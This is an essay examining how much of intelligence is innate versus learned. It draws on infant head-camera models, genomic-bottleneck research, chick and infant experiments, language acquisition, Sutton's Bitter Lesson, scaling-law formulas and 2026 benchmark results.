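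The network receives a video frame and something an adult said at about the same time, and gives the pair a similarity score. Training raises the score for pairs that occurred together and lowers it for mismatched ones. If someone says "look at the ball", the frame may show a ball, a carpet and a table. The carpet also appears during many other sentences, and people say "look at the" about almost everything. Over many examples, "ball" is the most useful word for picking out frames that show a ball.

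To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the child's recordings, and it had to choose the frame that matched. It was right about 62% of the time across 22 categories such as balls and cars, where guessing would score 25%. CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored about 67%. When the researchers instead trained the network on randomly matched frames and sentences, it did no better than chance. The original network did much worse with clean pictures of objects from outside the child's recordings, scoring about 35% across 64 categories, again with four choices.

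A fairly general learning method can pick up the meanings of some words from a tiny part of one child's experience. But matching a noun to a picture is a small part of language. The network can't speak or hold a conversation, and people had already transcribed the speech for it. It also benefited indirectly from the child's behavior, because he decided where to look and what to pick up, and adults often talked about whatever had his attention.

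Later projects have used more data and harder tests. Bria Long and colleagues collected nearly 500 hours of video from children in several families for the first release of *The BabyView Dataset* (2024). They found that models improved when trained on more of this video, but still did worse than models trained on curated data, especially on vision tasks.

In *BabyVLM* (2025), Shengao Wang and colleagues simplified pictures and captions from ordinary datasets to bring them closer to what an infant might encounter. Models trained on this data did better on the project's tests than models trained only on head-camera recordings, or on a similar amount of general-purpose data. *BabyVLM-V2*, released in December 2025, adapted ten tasks from a set of tests for young children, covering vocabulary, memory and spatial reasoning. A small model trained from scratch did well on these tasks and beat OpenAI's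 much larger GPT-4o on some. However, GPT-4o was an old model by then, and doing well on tests made for toddlers doesn't mean a model has a toddler's abilities.

### Why they learned so little

Limited computing power explains part of it. Turing had almost none, and Drescher's program ran out of memory. A modern laptop could run the schema mechanism for much longer, but the mechanism would still be learning about a grid. Giving it a camera wouldn't be enough. A small image of 100 by 100 points has 10,000 inputs instead of 140, and about 50 million pairs of inputs to consider. Today's computers can handle that many, but a single bright point is almost useless for predicting whether a toy is within reach. The mechanism works by finding individual signals that predict something, so a person or another learning system would first have to turn the image into meaningful signals.

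I therefore think that starting design, more than computing power, explains why the early machines learned so little. Their designers had found ways for the machines to learn which actions cause which results, and even to choose what to learn, but had no good general method for learning what to perceive.

 Vong's network had such a method, and it learned from raw video what Drescher had to supply by hand.

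Better bodies wouldn't have solved this problem. Cog had a far more elaborate body than the robot dog, yet Vong's network, which had no body, learned words that neither robot learned. But a physical robot can gather only so much experience, because it breaks, needs people to look after it, and can't run faster than real time. A simulated infant can run day and night, but it can learn only from a world that somebody has built.

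For the head-camera models, lack of data is a more plausible explanation. They saw about a hundredth of what the child saw, and larger collections produced better models. But results from *BabyVLM* suggest that the choice of data also matters. Nobody has recorded everything a child sees, hears and touches for two years, so it is still unclear whether a general learning method given the same experience would reach a two-year-old's abilities, or whether the child also starts with something these models lack.

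## How much of human and animal intelligence is there before experience?

People have general intelligence, so what they know at birth is evidence about how much designers need to build into a machine. Other animals are less versatile, but scientists can control their upbringing much more tightly. In this section, "experience" means what an animal or person senses and does in its own lifetime. For the models that researchers compare with animals and people, it means data meant to resemble what those animals and people sense and do.

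### Three encyclopedias for a brain

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is enough space for three copies of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, by Turing's figure for its size.

The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain, as the neuroscientist Zador (2019) calculated in *A critique of pure learning*. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 binary digits, so a list of where every synapse leads would need 3.7 × 10^15 digits. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome described nothing but the brain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, did a similar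 calculation for the cortex alone and found a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold gap.

By contrast, the genome of an animal with a very small brain has room to list every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. At nine bits per synapse, a full list would take about 63,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is in fact largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

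Zador calls the mismatch between the size of the human genome and the number of connections in the brain a genomic bottleneck. He concludes that in larger brains the genome must contain rules for growing connections instead of a list of them. These rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire up a simple grid of any size.

The calculation limits how much information can be innate, but it doesn't limit innate ability in the same way. Short rules might grow a brain that is very capable at birth, just as a short program can calculate pi. But almost all possible wirings have no short description, so innate wiring has to be regular enough for short rules to produce it.

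A model with 100 billion weights of 16 binary digits each is more than 250 times larger than the genome's 750 megabytes, and at Turing's rate sixty programmers could write a genome's worth of digits in about 270 years. People who want to hard-code intelligence might find this encouraging. But the 750 megabytes don't include the living cell that a genome needs to do anything, much as a program needs an interpreter. The genome also produces only a newborn, who needs years of experience to become a capable adult.

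### Behaviour without practice

Many other animals need much less time. Zador points out that spiders can hunt as soon as they are born, and that squirrels can jump from tree to tree within months. A child who asked what something was every three seconds, day and night, would get only about 10 million labelled examples in a year, roughly as many as developers used to train one system to answer questions about pictures. Zador thinks that even a far better learning method couldn't explain how quickly animals become competent, and that much of their behaviour must therefore be innate.

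An ability that appears early could still have been learned quickly, so experiments that change an animal's upbringing are better evidence. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with tunnels of different lengths and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups grow up to dig like their biological parents, whom they have never seen digging. Monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see any.

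Innate abilities are often only a framework for learning. When young rats first explore outside the nest, cells in the brain's hippocampus begin to respond to particular places, forming a map. The tendency to form a map is innate, but the rat has to learn the map itself, because no genome could contain the layout of a particular field. For the same reason, a fruit-eating animal might have an innate tendency to look for trees, but it has to find out where the local ones are.

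Zador explains this division of labour by comparing two imaginary species. One performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Shuvaev and colleagues model an animal's risk of dying in each period as its error rate multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 0.1, the first species loses 0.2% of its young per period and the second loses 5%. After five periods without improvement, about 99% of the first and 77% of the second are still alive. Learning is an advantage only if it eventually makes the second species better than the first, as it may when surroundings change within a lifetime. People spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, so the innate share of intelligence is hardest to judge in people.

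### Networks that work before training

Shuvaev and colleagues also tested whether a short description can produce a neural network that works without training. They used a large network that recognizes handwritten digits and much smaller "genomic" networks that generate its weights. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Train the large network briefly on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small networks to reproduce its weights. To generate a weight, a small network receives a ten-digit binary label for each of the two neurons involved.
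3. Replace the large network's weights with the small networks' version of them, and start again.

The small networks contained 1,973 adjustable numbers, and the large one contained 636,010. After 500 rounds, the large network they generated classified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with 10% with random weights and 98% with full training. When the small networks had only 613 numbers, the large network still scored 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score to chance, so the pattern of connections mattered, not just the overall distribution of weights.

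The method worked on harder tasks too. At 92-fold compression, a network for sorting photographs into ten categories started at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. At about 3,500-fold compression, a network for the video game BeamRider played almost perfectly from the start.

But all these tasks were known in advance. General intelligence also requires coping with new ones, and there the results were mixed. A network that started with compressed weights for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. The compressed photograph network began with a higher score but improved no faster than usual. Compression did help when the researchers copied only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, into a network learning to read house numbers. That network reached 50% after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with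 4.8 when they copied the layer uncompressed. Compression also helped a simulated cheetah, which ran normally instead of sliding on its back and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. So compression can remove habits that suit only one situation, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate only the connections between the modules of a larger one. The larger network read a string of binary digits and had to report whether the number of 1s among the last *n* was odd or even, for every *n* from 2 to 40. With 80 neurons per module, there are about 243,000 connections between modules. Training the small network meant adjusting far fewer numbers than training those connections directly, and the count of adjusted numbers barely grew as *n*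 increased. However, the task is very regular, since the answer for one more digit depends only on that digit and the previous answer. Short rules are probably enough for such a task, but it is much less clear that they are enough for a skill like stalking a mouse.

### Chicks that have seen one object

Newborn chicks can walk on their first day and don't need their parents, so researchers can control everything the chicks see. Chicks also imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Because they do this naturally, researchers don't have to train them to take part in an experiment.

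*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes an experiment on chicks that the psychologist Justin Wood published in 2013. The chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone in chambers with display screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one rotating through a limited range of views. In the second week, one screen showed this object from new angles, and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour from the angles the chicks were used to. The chicks spent more time near the object they had imprinted on. A chick that had only memorized images might have gone to the other screen, because a change of angle could alter the image more than a change of object did.

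*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists other abilities that chicks develop after seeing only one object, such as separating it from its background and keeping track of it when it is hidden. The paper calls this "one-shot" learning and contrasts it with the thousands or millions of labelled images that machines typically need. The comparison is misleading because a chick sees many images of that one object. At ten glimpses a second for twelve hours a day, it would get about 3 million in a week.

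A fairer test gives a machine the same views as a chick. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded what an agent moving around it would see, and trained neural networks on the recordings without labels. The networks also learned to recognize the object from new angles. They were convolutional, so they had some built-in assumptions about images. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports the same result for vision transformers, which have fewer such assumptions. The transformers learned partly from which views followed one another in time, as chicks do.

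These results weaken the case that chicks have innate knowledge of how objects look from different sides, since a general learning method can learn this from the same views. The networks' task was easier, though, because they learned from recordings and didn't have to move. In the embodied Turing test, artificial agents had to explore the virtual chamber. They developed something like imprinting but tended to recognize the object only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks recognized it from new ones. Chicks may therefore have an innate advantage in what they pay attention to and how they move, even if they have to learn what objects look like.

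### What infants seem to know

Chollet's list of assumptions to hard-code, which covers objects, agents, number and geometry, draws on the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge. Spelke thinks infants have a few innate systems, each for a different kind of thing, and that later learning builds on them.

Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at events. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth like a drawbridge. They then put a box behind it. The screen either stopped at the box or swung all the way back, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the second event, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to stay where it was and block the screen. Piaget thought infants developed such ideas later. Critics replied that the infants might just have preferred a screen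 that moved further, or a movement they had already seen. The infants had also had five months to learn about objects, far more experience than Wood's chicks had.

Researchers made similar claims about social knowledge. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Critics suggested that the infants only liked the climber's bouncing at the top. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested whether bouncing or helping explained the choice, and argued that infants do prefer helpers if the climber keeps looking towards its goal.

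Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to replicate a related study in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, even though Hamlin had given the researchers detailed advice.

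The largest test came from ManyBabies, a group of laboratories that run the same infant experiments. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports results for 567 infants in 37 laboratories. About 49% chose the helper, as expected by chance. In a comparison where the characters pushed an object with no goal of its own, about 56% chose the character that pushed it up, which wasn't reliably different from chance either.

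Infants may still prefer helpers under other conditions. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published in July 2026, found that infants looked longer at helpers in a story about a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and the ball story may produce a stronger effect than the hill story. But a preference that appears only in some stories, at eleven months, is weak evidence for innate moral knowledge.

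Another ManyBabies result is more relevant to the dispute about AI. In 1999 Marcus and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard new syllables, some in the same pattern ("wo fe fe") and some in a different one ("wo fe wo"). In the first experiment, 15 of 16 listened longer to the different pattern. Marcus concluded that infants can learn abstract rules with variables, which he had argued some kinds of neural network couldn't learn. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new syllables in 30 laboratories. It found no sign of rule learning among the 650 infants included, aged five to twelve months, and a statistical analysis strongly favoured no effect.

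Neither result shows that infants lack these abilities. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of ManyBabies projects and explains why such results are hard to interpret. An infant might look longer at something out of surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and the same infant may respond differently another day. The method can detect some things, since the project's first study confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song way adults talk to babies. But the same ambiguity affects the positive results, including the drawbridge study. The evidence for innate knowledge of helpers and abstract rules is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2010. These replications didn't test what infants know about objects and number, so they don't change the evidence for that part of Spelke's theory.

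### Too little language to learn from

The linguist Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that children know more about grammar than they could have learned from what they hear. For example, English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who heard only short sentences might think the rule was to move the first "is". That rule fails for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where it gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so a speaker has to know how the sentence is structured.

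The argument has three steps:

1. Most of what children hear fits both rules, and they rarely hear the longer questions that would rule out the wrong one.
2. Children nevertheless learn the right rule. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got 30 children aged three to five to ask a doll such questions, and none of them moved the wrong "is".
3. Something other than the data must therefore have favoured the right rule, and Chomsky held that it was innate knowledge of grammar.

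The first two steps show that children have a prior, but every learner has one. The last step needs more support, because a general preference for simple explanations might also favour the right rule. Children can learn from sentences like "The dogs that chased the cat are hungry" that words go together in groups, and once they have learned this, they may find the correct rule simpler than the wrong one.

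Language models form such questions correctly without an innate grammar, but they read far more than any child hears. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) point out in *Learning to Learn a Language* that a child is fluent after tens of millions of words, while developers train modern models on tens of trillions, about a million times as many. They attribute the whole gap to how much prior knowledge each learner starts with.

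That is probably too simple. Models use those trillions of words to learn many languages, programming, and a vast number of facts, as well as grammar. Children also see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak. The genome couldn't contain a substitute for so much text anyway. At six characters a word, its 750 megabytes would hold about 125 million words, so any innate help with language has to consist of general expectations. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich try to give a model such expectations using artificial sequences, as a later section describes.

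Training models on only as much language as a child gets is more informative than training them on far more. Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. Many of its tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair that differs in one grammatical detail. In the first year, the best entries did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024, the winning design learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. No entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models that year.

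Some successful entries trained on the same text many more times than a child could hear it. In 2025 the organisers limited the total amount of training, and the best entries again relied on new training objectives and network designs. So a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn most English grammar, but with less data the designers' choices matter more.

The results are less favourable to learning when the text is also the kind that children hear. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of adults talking to young children and tested them on questions like the one about the barking dog. The networks came closer to the wrong rule than to the right one. Children must have some advantage over those networks, but it could be an innate bias towards grammatical structure, a better general learning method, or the sights and conversations that transcripts leave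 out. The networks trained on one child's video, described earlier, had some of those sights, but they learned only what some common words refer to.

### If evolution is a kind of learning

Zador argues that evolution is a slow way of learning from data. He compares it to reinforcement learning, with the number of an animal's offspring as the reward. Over hundreds of millions of years of selection, genomes have come to reflect regularities in animals' environments. A rat can fear the smell of foxes without ever having met one because rats that lacked this fear were more likely to be killed and left fewer offspring.

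Artificial networks usually start with random weights, so training has to supply what animals get from both evolution and childhood learning. Zador suggests that "supervised learning", which means training on examples with the correct answers attached, could about as well be called "supervised evolution". If he is right, comparing a model's trillions of words with a child's millions isn't a fair test of how well each learns, because the child's total leaves out what evolution contributed.

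However, training changes a network's weights directly and keeps all of them, whereas evolution can only change the genome, which then has to grow a brain. Evolution also can't copy what an animal has learned into its genes. If a rat learns where a particular fox lives, its young have to find out for themselves. Shuvaev and colleagues did copy trained weights back into their artificial genome after each round, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

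They argue that natural selection can produce a similar result more slowly, through the Baldwin effect. Suppose every rat can learn to avoid foxes, but some are born a little warier and need fewer narrow escapes to learn it. More of those rats survive, so later generations need fewer still, until the fear is there from birth. Selection has only favoured rats that needed to learn less, although it looks as if they inherited what their ancestors learned. This works only for facts that stay true for many generations, so it could make a fear of foxes innate, but not knowledge of the Hungarian word for "dog".

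A foal's innate ability to walk isn't an example of successful hard-coding, because no designer wrote it. If evolution counts as learning, every naturally intelligent creature got its abilities from experience, either its own or its ancestors'. Designers might still be able to write an innate basis for general intelligence themselves, but nature provides no example of anyone doing so. The only process known to have produced such a basis is evolution, which needed an enormous amount of data.

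### The argument that nothing could be learned

Some philosophers have argued more generally that no process of learning could work without innate knowledge. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions an uneducated slave until the slave works out how to double the area of a square. Socrates concludes that the slave must have been remembering something he already knew. Jerry Fodor gave a modern version of the argument in 1975. He thought that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and checking the hypothesis against evidence. But you can't form a hypothesis about what "red" means unless you can already think of red, so Fodor concluded that basic concepts must be innate.

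The philosopher Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that deep learning has removed this kind of support. A network begins with no hypotheses, yet training can turn it into a system that uses language, recognizes objects or plays chess. In 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why such networks would never explain structured thinking. Rothschild thinks that claim is no longer plausible.

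Rothschild draws a much weaker conclusion about empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. The same training method works for pictures, text and games, which supports the idea that one learning mechanism could serve many purposes. But a shared mechanism can still start with different assumptions about different subjects, such as number or space. Successful networks also depend on structure that people designed, including convolution and attention. He therefore thinks that AI's success does not weaken the evidence for innate assumptions in infants. His argument also applies to people only if they learn in something like the way these systems do. There are some signs that they do, such as dopamine signals that track the difference between expected and actual rewards, but nobody has shown that the brain trains itself as a deep network does.

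Rothschild mentions a proposal by Cecilia Heyes and colleagues that evolution has mostly specialized perception, attention, motivation and movement, and has left the central mechanisms of learning fairly general. This would fit much of the animal evidence. On this view, a chick's urge to stay near the first object it sees would be innate, but it would have to learn what that object looks like from behind. The deer mice are harder to explain this way. Their innate differences might only be stronger or weaker urges to keep digging, but if the plan of the burrow is itself innate, evolution has built in something much more specific.

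## How far has learning from data with little built in gone?

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce whatever animals are born with. Most AI developers no longer try to code an equivalent by hand. They start with a general learning method and a lot of data, and their systems have become far more capable than Cyc or any robot researchers raised like a child. In this section, "experience" mostly means text that people have written. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.

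### Sutton's argument from four fields

The best-known argument for this approach is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which looks back at four fields in which researchers first tried to program what people know. In chess, most researchers wanted to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, with programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, methods based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and other features.

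Sutton draws four observations from this history:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which puts more computation into search and learning.

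All four claims are about the past, but Sutton's conclusion, that building in human ways of thinking fails in the long run, also covers fields where nobody yet knows the outcome. He is generalizing from four cases, which can't prove the conclusion.

He argues that the pattern should continue because computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a hand-written program scores 60 on some test, whatever computer it runs on. A learning program scores 20 but gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in computation, so it catches up after four such increases. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, that takes about 27 years, and until then the hand-written program seems like the better choice. But if the learning program stops improving at 50, it never catches up. The argument therefore depends on whether learning programs keep improving with more computation, which only experiments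 can show.

Sutton advises designers to build in only methods of discovery. He wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered." He would leave out simple ideas about space, objects, agents and symmetry, because he thinks the world's complexity is endless. Chollet proposes almost the opposite, which is to hard-code assumptions about objects, agents, number and geometry.

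His cases don't fully support that advice. As he says, learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. People wrote its search procedure, so the case shows one kind of hard-coding beating another. He says modern vision networks use only convolution and certain invariances, but those are built-in assumptions about symmetry. Convolution, for example, assumes that a cat on the left of a picture looks like a cat on the right. He also chose all four cases with hindsight.

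Language models are a better test because most of their progress came after Sutton published the essay. He doubts that they learn in the right way, for reasons covered in a later section.

### Why predicting the next word teaches so much

During training, a language model gets a score, called its loss, for each word it predicts. If the model gave the correct word a probability of *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 0.05 when *p* is 95%. Training lowers the average loss over an enormous amount of text, so it favours anything that helps the model predict some of those words.

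Grammar is one example. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the missing word is "are". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will usually be right, but here it would favour "is" and might give "are" a probability of only 10%, for a loss of 2.30. A model that keeps track of the subject might give "are" 90%, for a loss of 0.11. If the text contains enough sentences like this one, training will move the model from the shortcut towards the real rule. Ordinary speech to young children may contain too few of them, which could be one reason why the networks Yedetore and his colleagues trained on it came closer to the wrong rule for questions.

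To complete "The Hungarian word for 'dog' is ___" with *kutya*, a model must have stored the translation from other passages, because grammar alone doesn't provide it.

A third kind of sentence calls for a procedure: "Mary had 74 marbles, 38 fell down a drain, and she was left with ___." A model could memorize the answers to such problems, but there are about 5,000 combinations for up to 100 marbles and about 500,000 for up to 1,000, most of which will never have appeared in the training text. A model that has learned to subtract can answer all of them, and the procedure takes up far less space than a table of answers. Yudkowsky's parable draws the same contrast between a table of sums and an adder, but here training finds the procedure, and nobody has to explain subtraction to the machine.

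Training doesn't guarantee this result. A model may learn a method that works only for small numbers, or one that reliably gets only the last digit right. But memorizing the problems helps less as they become more varied. Neural networks also seem to be biased toward simple patterns, as Goldblum and colleagues found, which should help.

In-context learning probably arose in a similar way. Text is full of passages whose earlier parts indicate how they will continue, such as glossaries, price lists and exam papers with worked answers. After "sea: *mer*; bread: *pain*; dog:", the best prediction is *chien*, but a model can only work this out by inferring from the first two pairs that the list is English–French. In an English–German list, it would be *Hund*. A model that adapts to the pattern in its input, even a new one, has a lower loss than one that doesn't. Designers gave the network attention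 layers, but nobody wrote a procedure for learning from examples. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, although its developers had only trained it to predict text.

### How loss falls as models and data grow

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls smoothly as the computation used to train it increases. According to the paper's formula for using computation most efficiently, ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%.

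*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) proposed a formula that treats model size and data separately:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the average loss per token, which is a word or part of a word. *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from using finite data. The researchers fitted the constants to the results of more than 400 training runs.

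Those constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula to them. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens.

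The last column below gives the predicted loss for Chinchilla, the 2022 team's own model, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, about 20 per weight.

| Constants | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 |
| 2024 refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 |

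With the 2024 constants, the three terms are 1.817, 0.082 and 0.075. Training a model ten times larger on ten times as much text would take about a hundred times as much computation. The second and third terms would fall to 0.037 and 0.032, for a total of 1.886. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%, and even a perfect model would reach only 16.2%.

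Even a small fall in average loss can reflect a big gain in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a subtraction problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The model has more or less learned to subtract, but its average loss falls by only 0.002. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also warns that loss can be an imperfect guide to how well a model does particular tasks.

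The constants also affect how developers divide their computation between model size and data. For a model like Chinchilla, the 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per weight, whereas the refit implies about 20, the ratio Chinchilla's developers used. Many developers use far more text than this because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) notes that Meta did so with its LLaMA models.

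The formula is only approximate. It assumes that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models, but Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that large models benefit more. They added one more constant, an exponent on the sum of the size and data terms, and report that this makes the formula's prediction errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller.

Long-range forecasts have a more basic problem, which is that scaling curves with different constants can fit the same training runs equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published collections of runs and found that equally good fits gave estimates that differed by a factor of 14 to 146 for the computation a much larger model would need to reach a given loss. The first part of a curve that falls steeply towards a high floor can look just like the first part of one that falls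 gently towards a low floor. The scaling curves therefore support Sutton's argument over the range that researchers have measured, but they are a poor guide to what happens far beyond it.

### What the strongest models could do by late 2026

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles designed to resist memorization. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best models scored in single digits when the test came out in March 2025. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54.2%, according to company figures that Buntz (2025) collected in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports 95.0%, along with 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath,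 a mathematics benchmark. These three scores are OpenAI's own results, taken at whichever effort setting scored highest.

OpenAI also says Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240. Astra could draw on a large mathematical literature, but it can't have copied the new bound, because nobody had written it down yet.

Newer models came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 improved most in robotics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, where a model uses camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot. The previous version scored 27.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored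 29.8%.

Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, and an Anthropic employee predicts that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too" (both quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). That prediction is early, because Anthropic is describing its own model, whose training data may have included similar tasks. But Fable 5.2 did better on RoboDojo than most systems built specifically for robots, which is the pattern Sutton described.

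These results also bear on the dispute over symbolic reasoning. When Browning and LeCun wrote about it in the GPT-3 era, critics saw such reasoning as the latest limit that neural networks couldn't overcome. One image generator, asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. Marcus took failures like these as evidence that a network would never truly reason with symbols unless they were built in. Browning and LeCun replied that critics had announced several earlier limits, including the need for hand-labelled data, and that researchers had overcome each one.

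High scores in advanced mathematics are strong evidence that networks can learn to work with symbols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote down the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented, although its score depended heavily on the harness, as the next section explains. A system that can state rules and use them correctly has the ability that Marcus thought designers would have to build in, though this doesn't show that the network stores symbols internally the way Cyc does.

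### Where they still fail

The same models do badly on some ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all the FrontierMath problems, scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of routine business tasks. The best score in November was still only 53.9%, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A person who could do research-level mathematics would probably find most office work easier. The researcher Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because its abilities are so uneven.

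Reliability is another weakness. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test on real spreadsheets and financial reports. A model with a 91% chance of getting each question right would score about the same. That rate is good for a single answer, but a job that needs ten correct answers in a row would succeed only about 39% of the time.

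Models also still state falsehoods as facts. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on a factual recall test that runs from −100 to +100, but that score was only 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Some independent researchers doubt that high benchmark scores show general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that ARC Prize's games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike in most of life.

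These failures do not prove that something has to be built in, because the scores are changing too quickly. On AutomationBench, successive versions of Claude Fable released in 2026 scored 17.4%, 31.4% and 51.4%. Developers may have trained the later versions on similar tasks, which would make the gains less general than they look. Even so, the earlier versions would have lacked training that developers could provide, rather than reached the limit of learning.

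### The supply of text

A more serious difficulty is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but people don't write more to meet developers' need for text. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes an essay in which David Silver and Sutton argue that developers will eventually run out of good human data, and that some discoveries lie beyond anything people have written. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was already talking about "peak data" in 2024.

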